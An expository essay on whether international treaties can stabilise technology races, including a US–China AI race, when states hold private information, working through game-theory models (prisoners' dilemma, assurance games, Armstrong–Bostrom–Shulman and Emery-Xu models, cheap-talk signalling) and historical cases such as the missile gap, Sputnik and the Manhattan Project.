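# Whether international treaties can stabilise technology races when states hold private information about their progress

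## What would it mean for a treaty to stabilise a technology race?

A technology race is a contest between states to be the first to develop a new capability. The United States built the atomic bomb believing that Germany was trying to do the same, and in the 1950s it competed with the Soviet Union to put the first satellite into orbit. Many officials and researchers now describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and China as such a race. Governments have long used treaties to restrain military competition by capping the number of certain weapons, banning others or opening their bases to inspectors. Such treaties are harder to write and keep in a technology race because each government usually knows much more about its own programme than about its rival's. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose,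 something that one state knows and its rival does not is called private information.

### Building more and getting there first

In *Arms Races*, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) distinguished quantitative from qualitative arms races. In a quantitative race, each state builds more of the weapons it already has. France and Germany expanded their armies this way between 1871 and 1914, each regularly responding to the other's increases. In a qualitative race, each state tries to replace its weapons with better ones, as navies did when they moved from sail to steam and from wooden hulls to iron. Huntington wrote that governments ask "How much?" in a quantitative race and "How soon?" in a qualitative one. He compared a quantitative race to a marathon and a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line.

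Huntington thought that being first with a new weapon gave a state only a brief advantage. France laid down four ironclad warships in 1858, and by May 1861 it had fifteen built or under construction against Britain's seven. Five years later Britain had nineteen and France thirteen. The Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen bomb only ten months after the United States. He argued that separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time, and that the years it takes to turn a design into a fleet give a rival time to hear of it and start its own. He concluded that states should limit numbers of weapons and leave innovation alone, which goes against the idea of a treaty on technology. In his view, new weapons keep erasing old leads and so bring rivals closer to equality. A ban on a new weapon might push them back into building up existing ones, which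 he considered more likely to lead to war.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give two reasons for thinking that races for powerful new technologies are more dangerous than races to build battleships. First, the winner may suddenly gain great power over its rivals, whereas a few more battleships would shift the balance only slightly. Second, the work can cause a disaster that harms everyone, whoever wins. Anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory killed people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. A state can lower the risk of disaster by checking and testing more, but this slows it down and makes its rival more likely to get there first.

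Researchers disagree about how much a state would gain by winning an AI race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions that would have to hold for the first state with superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task) to dominate the others by force. The leap in capability would have to be abrupt, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one, and it would have to undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers it far from clear that AI will ever give a state such an advantage, but notes that a small lead in AI might compound into a large one. This was not true of any race on Huntington's list, since weapons such as ironclads did not help to design their successors. States' beliefs about AI may affect their behaviour as much as the facts do. A government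 convinced that its rival is about to gain permanent dominance has a motive to attack while it still can, even if it is wrong about the technology.

### Safer, slower or less likely to end in war

A treaty could stabilise a technology race in three senses. It could make the race safer, if states cut fewer corners in testing and control. It could slow the race or halt it for a time. Or it could reduce the chance of a preventive attack, in which a state attacks a rival to stop it from becoming stronger.

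A treaty may well achieve one of these and miss the others. Common testing standards might prevent accidents but leave both states racing at almost the same speed, and the state that was behind just as afraid of what the leader meant to do with the technology. By contrast, Patell and Guest examine a policy under which the United States would commit itself never to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, while continuing to develop it. Rivals that believed the commitment would have less reason to attack, but AI development would be no slower and no safer.

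A pause can increase the fear of attack because it fixes the current ranking. Between 1912 and 1914, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, repeatedly suggested that Britain and Germany both stop building warships for a while. Britain was ahead, and Huntington reports that the Germans could see no advantage in pausing. A state that is behind and expects the leader to speed up as soon as the pause ends may decide that the pause is the best time to attack.

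Limits can also shift competition to another area. Huntington observed that disarmament agreements seldom disarm anyone, because states move their effort from the restricted area into others, and that caps on numbers tend to push that effort into innovation. He welcomed this, but it is a problem for anyone worried about the dangers of new technology, since a treaty could meet all its targets and still speed up the race to develop that technology.

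### What a state can hide

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why rivals often do not tell each other the truth, even though doing so could in principle clear up much of their uncertainty. War is costly for both sides, so under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both would prefer to fighting. But a government that knows its own strength and resolve can hope for a better deal by misstating them, and its rival knows this and discounts what it says. In a technology race, the same incentive affects what a state reveals about its progress, its motives and its compliance with any agreement, and these call for different remedies.

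The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a mistaken belief about Soviet progress. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Soviet disclosure that the Americans could check might have removed the reason for their build-up, but it would also have exposed Khrushchev's bluff.

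Disclosure would have done little to ease British fears of the German navy before the First World War, because Britain could already see the ships and was worried about their purpose. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, wrote to King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became the stronger, "the German Army can conquer this country", whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes the letter as an example of how one state's means of defence threaten another. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral behind the German programme, foresaw a "danger zone" in which Britain might destroy his fleet before it was strong enough, and hoped that friendly diplomacy would prevent an attack during that period. Friendly words do little to settle doubts about motives, because a hostile state can use them too. Reassurance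 requires conduct that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating. Germany was in a poor position to offer this because, in Jervis's judgement, its navy was indeed an instrument against Britain.

In 1909 the British government suspected that Germany was secretly building more warships than it had announced, and ordered four extra Dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. The suspicion proved groundless. No treaty bound Germany to its announced programme, but a treaty would have raised the same question of whether Germany was keeping to its word. In either case, the remedy would have been monitoring, which means collecting information about what the other side is doing. Good enough monitoring would have shown whether the ships in German yards matched the number announced. But even inspectors who count every ship, or every computer chip, learn little about what a government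 will want to do with them in five years' time.

### Two games and a commitment problem

Two small games show why a rival's motives matter so much. In each, two states choose at the same time whether to hold back or to race, and each ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The number before the comma is state A's ranking and the number after it is state B's. Jervis used both games to analyse arms competition. This is the prisoners' dilemma:

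| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have preferred the 3 that mutual restraint offers. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. A treaty that merely records a promise to hold back has no effect here, since each state still gains by breaking it. The treaty has to change the payoffs, for instance by making secret racing likely to be detected and lowering the payoff to a state that is caught.

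The other game is the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. The only difference is that each state now prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead of a rival that has held back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does best to hold back if B holds back and to race if B races, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other. If the rankings are treated as amounts, A should hold back whenever it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. If the payoff for holding back while B races falls from 1 to −5, A needs to be at least 87.5 per cent sure. Jervis considered this fear of exploitation the strongest force behind such rivalries. A state can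 wait to see what its rival does only if it expects to survive being cheated.

A government may not know which of the two games it is in, because it does not know how its rival ranks the outcomes. Game theorists call a hidden characteristic like this a player's type. A state's type may be its willingness to cheat, the strength of its laboratories, or how much it fears a disaster. Two governments that both want restraint can end up racing because each suspects the other would exploit its restraint.

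Scholars of AI also disagree about which game describes the race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents it as a prisoners' dilemma. The paper defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. By this measure, any country that slows down for safety loses security if its rival does not, so competition drives safety to the lowest workable level. This conclusion follows almost directly from the formula, which leaves out the harm a disaster would do. Katzke and Futerman include that harm, along with the risks of war and of extreme concentration of power at home, and conclude that the race is an assurance game.

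*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race that carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the two states are nearly level and give that risk little weight, the only equilibrium is a race. As they give it more weight, the situation can turn into an assurance game, and then into one in which each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. The model also allows an outcome that neither table above can show, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races on. Outsiders cannot easily see how much a government fears catastrophe, so the type of game is itself partly private information.

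Even with complete information, states would still face a commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot convince others that it will keep a promise it will later want to break. Fearon traces preventive war to this problem. A rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength in return for peace now, but the declining state knows that its rival would have reason to break the promise once strong. Jervis points out that leaders also cannot bind their successors, and Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect a government's aims to become more aggressive as overwhelming power comes within reach. The usual remedy is repeated dealings, because a state that cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation, but the winner of a decisive race might not need that cooperation.

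The leading model of information in technology races, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, does not include treaties. Its two states choose how much safety to give up for speed, with varying knowledge of each other's capability, and cannot make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues name agreements as a subject for future research. The work they cite in their introduction on the potential of treaties, by Andrew Kydd and Scott Straus, models outside intervention to prevent atrocities.

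Newer research has begun to add agreements to the game. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower who each decide whether to pause or advance. Their preferences are ranked as in the prisoners' dilemma, so both advance without an agreement. Monitoring helps if it exposes an advance while there is still time to respond. Each government will accept monitoring only if the burden is no greater than the amount by which it prefers cooperation to an open race. However, the game covers a single review period and treats a late breakout (a secret or sudden advance beyond what the agreement allows) as irreversible, so it has no later round in which anyone could punish the cheat.

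## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

A treaty could require each state to disclose its progress to its rival. This might have calmed American fears of a missile gap. But a government may instead learn that its rival is only a few months behind. Formal models of technology races suggest that states take more care when they learn that they are far apart, and less when they learn that they are close.

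### When the better performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models, designed for teams competing to build the first true AI. It works the same way for two states. Each state has a capability x, which represents its talent, money and know-how and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum μ. Each state then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work down, so a state's performance in the race is x − s. The state with the higher performance wins and uses the technology. It succeeds with probability s; otherwise, it causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

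A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. Enmity, η, is how much a state loses when its rival wins safely instead of itself. At η = 0 a state does not care who wins, and at η = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The examples below use η = 0.9, a bitter rivalry. When the maximum capability μ is large, capability usually decides the race, because giving up every precaution adds only 1 to a state's performance.

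Suppose that both states know both capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can draw level by choosing s − Δ. Winning in this way would be worth s − Δ to the laggard, because that is the chance that its less careful project succeeds. Letting the leader win would be worth (1 − η)s. The leader is secure at the point where the laggard gains nothing by overtaking:

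s − Δ = (1 − η)s, which gives s = Δ/η.

The leader chooses a safety level of min(1, Δ/η), where Δ is the gap between it and the laggard and 1 is the maximum level of safety. It has no reason to be less careful, since it is already winning, and if it were more careful, the laggard would overtake it. With η = 0.9, a gap of 0.45 leads to a 50 per cent risk of disaster and a gap of 0.09 to a 90 per cent risk. Once the gap reaches 0.9, the laggard no longer finds overtaking worth the danger, and the leader can take full precautions.

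When capabilities are private, each state knows its own and must guess its rival's. More capable states still perform better in equilibrium, so a state with capability x wins with probability x/μ. Suppose that safety rises with capability at a constant rate, s = ax, so that performance rises at the rate 1 − a. If a state lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it loses εx/μ through the extra risk of disaster. It also beats an additional ε/[(1 − a)μ] of its possible rivals, which would otherwise have narrowly outperformed it. Beating such a rival instead of losing to it is worth ηs. Setting the loss equal to the gain gives x(1 − a) = ηax, so a = 1/(1 + η). At η = 0.9, a state's safety is its capability divided by 1.9, up to the maximum of 1. The weakest states take the greatest risks because they expect to lose otherwise.

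If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same level of safety and each has an even chance of winning. A state that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε loses ε/2 and gains ηsε/μ. These balance at s = μ/(2η), again capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

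The table uses these formulas to give the risk of disaster for particular pairs of rivals at η = 0.9, before and after each state learns the other's capability.

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Risk if private | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 26% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 26% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 79% | 67% |

Disclosure removes the risk for the distant rivals in the top row and more than triples it for the close rivals in the middle row. It reduces the risk somewhat in the bottom row, where both states are weak and each would otherwise have gambled because it assumed the other was stronger. For any leader with a capability below 1.9, disclosure makes this race safer if the laggard has less than about 53 per cent of the leader's capability, and more dangerous if it has more. The general formula for this threshold, as a fraction of the leader's capability, is 1/(1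 + η).

### Averaging over all rivals

A treaty's drafters would not know in advance which pair of rivals they were dealing with, so the average risk matters too. If two capabilities fall at random between 0 and μ, a gap of Δ between them has density 2(μ − Δ)/μ², which means that small gaps are the most common. Multiplying this by the leader's risk and adding up over all gaps gives the average risk with public information, for μ of at least η:

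∫₀^η (1 − Δ/η) · 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ = η/μ − η²/(3μ²).

With private information the winner's own capability determines the risk, and the larger of two random capabilities has density 2x/μ². For μ up to 1 + η, the average risk is

∫₀^μ (1 − x/(1 + η)) · 2x/μ² dx = 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)).

For larger μ it is (1 + η)²/(3μ²), because winners with capability above 1 + η take full precautions. At η = 0.9, the three scenarios compare as follows.

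| Capabilities are | μ = 1 | μ = 1.44 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to both | 44% | 20% | 0% |
| Private | 65% | 49% | 13% |
| Public | 63% | 49% | 27% |

At μ = 3, public information doubles the risk of disaster. With private information, a disaster can happen only if both states have a capability below 1.9, which is true of 40 per cent of pairs. With public information, it can happen whenever the gap between their capabilities is below 0.9, which is true of 51 per cent of pairs, including many in which both states are strong. As μ grows further, the chance that both states are weak falls in inverse proportion to the square of μ, while the chance that they are close in capability falls only in inverse proportion to μ. At μ = 1, almost every pair is both weak and close, and disclosure makes little difference on average.

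Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as the teams know more, and called this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true information. They acknowledged that public information can be safer than private when μ and enmity are both low. The table shows that this can be true even at high enmity if μ is low enough.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, who later generalised this model, give [(η + 1)³ + η²]/(3η) as the value of μ above which public information is riskier than private information. The cube appears to be a mistake. Setting the public risk, η/μ − η²/(3μ²), equal to the private risk, (1 + η)²/(3μ²), gives μ = [(1 + η)² + η²]/(3η), with a square. The squared version holds only when the resulting μ is at least 1 + η, which requires enmity, η, of no more than about 0.62. At η = 0.9, the other expression for private risk applies, and the two risks are equal at a μ of about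 1.44. The printed formula gives 2.84, but at μ = 2 public information already carries a 38 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for private information.

### When luck matters

In a real race, the better performer can lose. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor, although Soviet scientists had already discovered that it would work and failed to apply this to their own programme. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give this example in a summary of their work for the Effective Altruism Forum. Their model keeps capability, safety and enmity as they were but changes the rule for who wins. If state i has performance kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ, its probability of beating state j is

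e^(m·kᵢ) / [e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)].

This is a logistic rule in which m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 2, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues use a similar rule in their study of a moratorium, with a measure of technological uncertainty in place of 1/m.

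Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when the method is known and only needs to be carried out faster. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an earlier draft of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, applies this to AI. The race is likely to be indecisive if researchers must still find the right algorithm, but a lead is worth much more if they only need to run known algorithms on more computing power.

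When two rivals know they are exactly level, each wins half the time, so cutting safety by a small amount ε lowers a rival's expected payoff by ε/2. Under the logistic rule, the cut also raises its chance of winning by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(mη). With η = 0.9, the resulting risk of disaster is 78 per cent at m = 10, 63 per cent at m = 6 and 44 per cent at m = 4. Below about m = 2.2, both rivals take full precautions because cutting safety would raise their chance of winning too little to be worthwhile. A state that knows only its own capability reacts less sharply to a change in m because it cannot tell whether the race is close.

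As decisiveness falls, then, the risk drops faster with public information than with private. For μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the riskier scenario switches near m = 6. Below this, private capabilities are more dangerous, and above it, public ones are. The earlier draft gives some numbers on either side. At m = 4, average safety is 0.64 with private information and 0.69 with public. At m = 7, it is 0.55 and 0.53. (The draft prints an enmity of 0.2 beside these figures, evidently a slip for 0.9, because at 0.2 even level rivals would take full precautions.)

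These differences are small compared with the effect of decisiveness itself, partly because of the choice of μ. At μ = 1.44, the public and private risks are almost exactly equal when m is infinite, so public information is worse only at finite values of m above 6, and only modestly. In a contest where capabilities vary more widely, such as μ = 3, disclosure could do much more harm at high decisiveness. The switch at m = 6 is therefore specific to this example. No one has measured m for a real race, so a government could not tell whether its own race had passed 6.

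Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that a race in which no state knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, is never riskier than one in which each state knows only its own. A state that does not know its own strength cannot conclude that it is weak and must gamble. This result is of little use for a treaty, because a treaty cannot remove what governments already know about their own laboratories. But it suggests that a state's discovery of its own weakness can be dangerous even before its rival learns anything.

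In this basic version only the winner can cause a disaster. Tests by the eventual loser might cause one too, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both states' precautions count. Risk is higher in these races, because each state's precautions slow it down just as much but bring it only part of the benefit. If neither state knows its capability, with μ = 1.44, η = 0.9 and m without limit, each state's safety falls from 0.80 when only the winner's precautions count to 0.44 when both states' count equally. A government that dreads an accident will also take fewer precautions if its rival does not dread one, in order to keep up.

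### The missile gap, Sputnik and two bomb programmes

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with several historical races. None of these races has a measure of safety or decisiveness, so a programme's speed often has to serve as a proxy for its risk.

They treat the missile gap as a race with private information in which the United States wrongly believed itself far behind. That belief led it to hurry, as the model would suggest for a state that considers itself weak. But in the model, states with private information still have an accurate idea of how capabilities are distributed, which the Americans lacked, and nobody can bluff as Khrushchev did. What happened next fits the model less well. In 1961 the United States learned that it was far ahead, yet by 1965 it had built more than 1,000 missiles. If discovering a wide gap calms a race, this one should have slowed. The missile gap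 was also largely a contest to build more of a weapon that both sides already had, which Huntington called a quantitative race, rather than a race to develop a new weapon first.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as their example of a close race with public information. President Eisenhower was in no hurry to launch an American satellite until the Soviet Union put one into orbit in October 1957. His government then prioritised a programme that had been repeatedly delayed. An American test failed in December, and a satellite reached orbit in January 1958. Disclosure clearly sped up the race, but closeness may not have been the reason, since the Americans had also just found out that they were behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the episode of Khrushchev's missile boast separately, as a wide gap with private information, but the two episodes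 were closely connected. Khrushchev made the boast in the same month as the launch, and the rocket that carried Sputnik was a modified intercontinental missile. In both cases the United States hurried because it thought the Soviet Union was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also concede that the space race probably carried less risk than most technology races.

The paper uses South Africa as an example of secrecy keeping a race calm. South Africa ran a secret nuclear weapons programme from 1971, assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, shortly before it dismantled them all. The bombs were fission weapons, although the paper calls the first one thermonuclear, which is a far more complex design. The United States suspected the programme and stopped exporting nuclear fuel, but no rival started a bomb programme in response. The case shows that secrecy can avoid provoking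 other states, but it is a weak test of the model, which assumes that two states are already racing. South Africa was decades behind the superpowers and had no close competitor, so it is hard to see why the paper includes it among races with a small gap.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb could be built soon. American spending on the project reached 0.4 per cent of national income by 1944, and in July 1945 the Trinity test went ahead although some of the physicists still worried about Teller's fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The model predicts this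 pattern, but decisiveness was not the only thing that changed, because the war also began in these years and raised enmity. Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity, so something other than the race against Germany must by then have been driving the schedule. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became apparent that Germany would lose.

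The same project offers better evidence that disclosure can calm a race. Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to support research on the bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for it if he had known the Germans would fail. This is one person's hindsight, but it describes a race that began because a wide gap between the rivals was hidden.

### The frustrated laggard

In the models discussed so far, a state that learns it is far behind gives up trying to win. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows that a lagging state may instead keep trying if it is hostile enough and not too far behind. In this model, states can wait rather than choose a level of safety once and for all.

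Each of the two states has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and can see the other's level. In every period, a state may deploy the technology or hold off, and it has some chance of advancing to the next level. The most powerful version that its knowledge allows is also the riskiest, but a state at level 2 can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment at level 3 carries no risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which again stands for enmity.

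A laggard at level 1 facing a leader at level 2 has only one version to deploy, and it is dangerous. If it waits, it may lose. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally capable at much lower risk and has a fair chance of reaching level 3 first. A laggard that hates to lose may therefore take the risk while it is behind and become more careful once it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace in which runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, those far behind give up, and those in between can win only by cheating.

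Whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, Stafford and colleagues' term for the chance that deploying the laggard's level-1 version ends the race, by victory or disaster. For suitable values of the model's other quantities, this product has two thresholds. Above the higher one, the laggard gambles and a gap is more dangerous. Between the two, the laggard waits until it has caught up, both states then deploy, and a tie is more dangerous. Below the lower one, neither state deploys anything until it is safe. The broad pattern also appears in versions with three states, and in versions where a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

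Stafford and colleagues disagree with Emery-Xu and colleagues because their models differ on whether a state can wait. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two tied rivals must choose their level of safety at once, and each can gain an edge only by cutting it. Stafford and colleagues let tied rivals hold back in the hope of winning later with a safe version. Waiting is most valuable when better knowledge is likely to arrive soon and the rival is unlikely to win in the meantime. If one period of delay could lose the race for good, tied rivals have more reason to rush, as Emery-Xu and colleagues describe.

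Experiments offer some support for the idea that falling behind leads people to take more risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of a race game by Domingos and Han in which a safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race ends after a number of rounds unknown to the players, and only the winner faces the risk built up by its unsafe moves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants turned to unsafe moves when they fell behind, though they made fewer of them when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. This finding also fits the missile gap and Sputnik. But in such a game the risk falls on the player who takes it, so the results are weak evidence of how people weigh a disaster that would harm everyone.

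Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, the most powerful version carries a risk of about 18 per cent each time a state deploys it, and the laggard holds off. If researchers reduce the risk to 16 per cent, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. Further improvements do make the race safer. A treaty to pool the results of safety research could therefore make the race more dangerous if the research reduced the risk only slightly.

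### What a treaty on disclosure would change

Under both models, a treaty that requires states to disclose their progress could help in some circumstances but not all. Early in a race, when nobody knows what will work, a state gains little by cutting corners against a close rival, and disclosure can correct a false belief that it is behind. Late in a race, when the route is clear, two close rivals may learn from the same disclosure that the next few months will decide the winner. A treaty that only requires disclosure can therefore reduce the risk of disaster early in a race and raise it later, even if its terms do not change. Learning that it is far behind may also fail to calm a hostile laggard that already has something it could deploy.

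Disclosure agreements are hard to negotiate because the value of disclosure to a state depends on the progress it would reveal. States could agree to exchange information before either knew how close the race was, but a government usually knows something about its own progress when it decides whether to sign. A state far ahead may want to prove its lead in the hope that its rival will give up, while a state barely ahead has reason to stay quiet. Its silence may then reveal that its lead is small, because a state with a large lead would have disclosed it.

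In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states cannot choose what to disclose, and they cannot spy, although espionage probably brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Decisiveness is also fixed and known to both sides, whereas in the race for the atomic bomb it rose as the physics became clearer. In reality, a state might cut corners because it believes its rival expects a decisive race, even if it does not expect one itself. The model also fixes the number of competitors and their budgets, so disclosure cannot lead a state to enter or leave the race. In their summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, they warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

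In some newer models, competitors can observe each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), AI firms see a rival's internal capabilities only after a delay. The delay would matter most late in a close race, when the order of the competitors could change before a report arrived. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers when firms stop developing a dangerous technology. Perfect transparency can help them coordinate on stopping, but the paper conjectures that this might reverse if the second firm's technology adds almost as much to the danger as the leader's, because one firm's stopping would then make it safer for the others to carry on.

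The most important omission is an agreement on safety itself. In the earlier example, two states have public capabilities 0.09 apart, η = 0.9, and the better performer always wins. Without an agreement, the leader's expected payoff is 0.1 and the laggard's is 0.01, because a disaster is very likely. If both were bound to take full precautions, the leader would still win, but safely, and the payoffs would rise tenfold to 1 and 0.1. Yet the laggard could win by secretly lowering its safety from 1 to just under 0.91, which would raise its payoff from 0.1 to about 0.91. If capabilities were disclosed, both states could see how much they would gain from such an agreement, but neither could see whether the other was keeping to it.

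## When can rivals believe each other's promises of restraint?

When two states promise each other to take full precautions or to pause, each must judge whether the other means it. How sure each needs to be depends on what it stands to gain and lose. The table below shows an assurance game in which a state that holds back while its rival races gets nothing. The numbers measure how much each outcome is worth to a state, rather than just ranking the outcomes.

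| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A will hold back only if p is at least 2/3. More generally, p must be at least loss/(loss + gain), where the loss is what a state loses by holding back when its rival races (here 2 − 0 = 2) and the gain is what it gains by holding back when its rival does too (4 − 3 = 1). A government that is only 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back will therefore race, even if both governments would prefer that neither did.

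If every government either had these payoffs or raced regardless, mutual restraint could survive as long as no more than a third of them raced regardless. That limit can be much lower when governments differ in how strongly racing tempts them.

### How a little suspicion spreads

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each privately knows its own cost of arming, c, which includes political and moral reluctance as well as money. If neither state arms, both receive 0. A state that arms loses c, but gains g if its rival does not arm. A state that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d, which is more than any state's cost of arming. States with a cost below g arm whatever their rival does. All other states want to arm only if their rival does, as in an assurance game.

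Suppose that d is 100, g is 2 and costs range evenly from 0 to 80. Only 2.5 per cent of states have a cost below 2 and always arm. A state that expects its rival to arm with probability p will arm too if its own cost is below

pd + (1 − p)g.

At p = 2.5 per cent this comes to 4.45, so states with costs between 2 and 4.45 also arm. That raises the share that arms to 5.6 per cent, so states with costs up to about 7.5 arm too. The share passes a quarter at the fifth step and a half at the eighth, and every state arms at the eleventh. These are steps in the governments' reasoning, and they all happen before anyone has built anything.

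Baliga and Sjöström's condition for this result uses F(c), the share of states with a cost below c. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, universal arming is the only equilibrium, however small g is. The condition holds for any even spread of costs but fails when few states have low costs. If 2.5 per cent of states always armed and all the rest had costs between 40 and 80, the suspicion would stop at the first step, because no state would have a cost just above 2. Universal arming would still be an equilibrium, but so would restraint by everyone except the 2.5 per cent.

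The spread also requires doubt on both sides. If everyone knew one state's cost, and it was above 4.45, that state could safely hold back, and its rival would do the same unless it was one of the few that always arm. In the example, 94 per cent of states have a cost above 4.45. A treaty might therefore do a lot of good by making just one government's motives plain, but a leader's priorities are much harder to show than physical facilities such as shipyards.

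### When talk is enough

Baliga and Sjöström regard a treaty that no authority can enforce as cheap talk, a message that any state can send freely and that binds nobody. Every state wants its rival to stay unarmed, so every state has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if states simply divided into tough ones that said so and gentler ones that promised peace, a race would be certain.

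They found a less obvious arrangement that works. Before deciding whether to arm, both states publicly say either "Dove" or "Hawk". "Very tough" states, which have the lowest costs of arming, and "normal" states, which have the highest, say Dove. "Fairly tough" states, in between, say Hawk. If both say Hawk, neither arms. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, very tough states arm and normal ones do not.

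Each group has its own reason to send the message it does. Normal states say Dove because a Hawk message would draw them into more races. Very tough states say Dove because they hope to arm against a rival that does not. Fairly tough states mostly want to do whatever their rival does, and saying Hawk guarantees this. By identifying themselves, they also help the others, because this leaves a gap in costs between the very tough and normal states that say Dove, and suspicion can no longer spread from the very tough to the normal.

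If T is the share of very tough states and H the share of fairly tough ones, two equations fix the borders between the groups. On the border between very tough and fairly tough, a state's cost c satisfies Hc = (1 − T − H)g, because saying Hawk saves the state c whenever it meets another Hawk but gives up the chance to gain g from a normal state. On the border between fairly tough and normal, (1 − 2H)c = Td, because a state that says Dove and holds back will arm less often but sometimes lose d to a very tough rival. The table shows the solutions for the earlier example, with costs from 0 to 80 and d = 100. Without talk, both states would arm in every row.

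| Gain from arming alone (g) | States that always arm | Neither arms | One arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.125% | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| 0.008 | 0.01% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of a race falls almost to zero as states that always arm become rare. In this example, only about one state in 10,000 can be of this type if restraint is to prevail 95 per cent of the time. If g rises above about 6, so that 7.5 per cent of states always arm, the arrangement breaks down. There are also other equilibria. In one, each state ignores whatever the other says. In another, the states' messages still convey information, but restraint prevails only about half the time.

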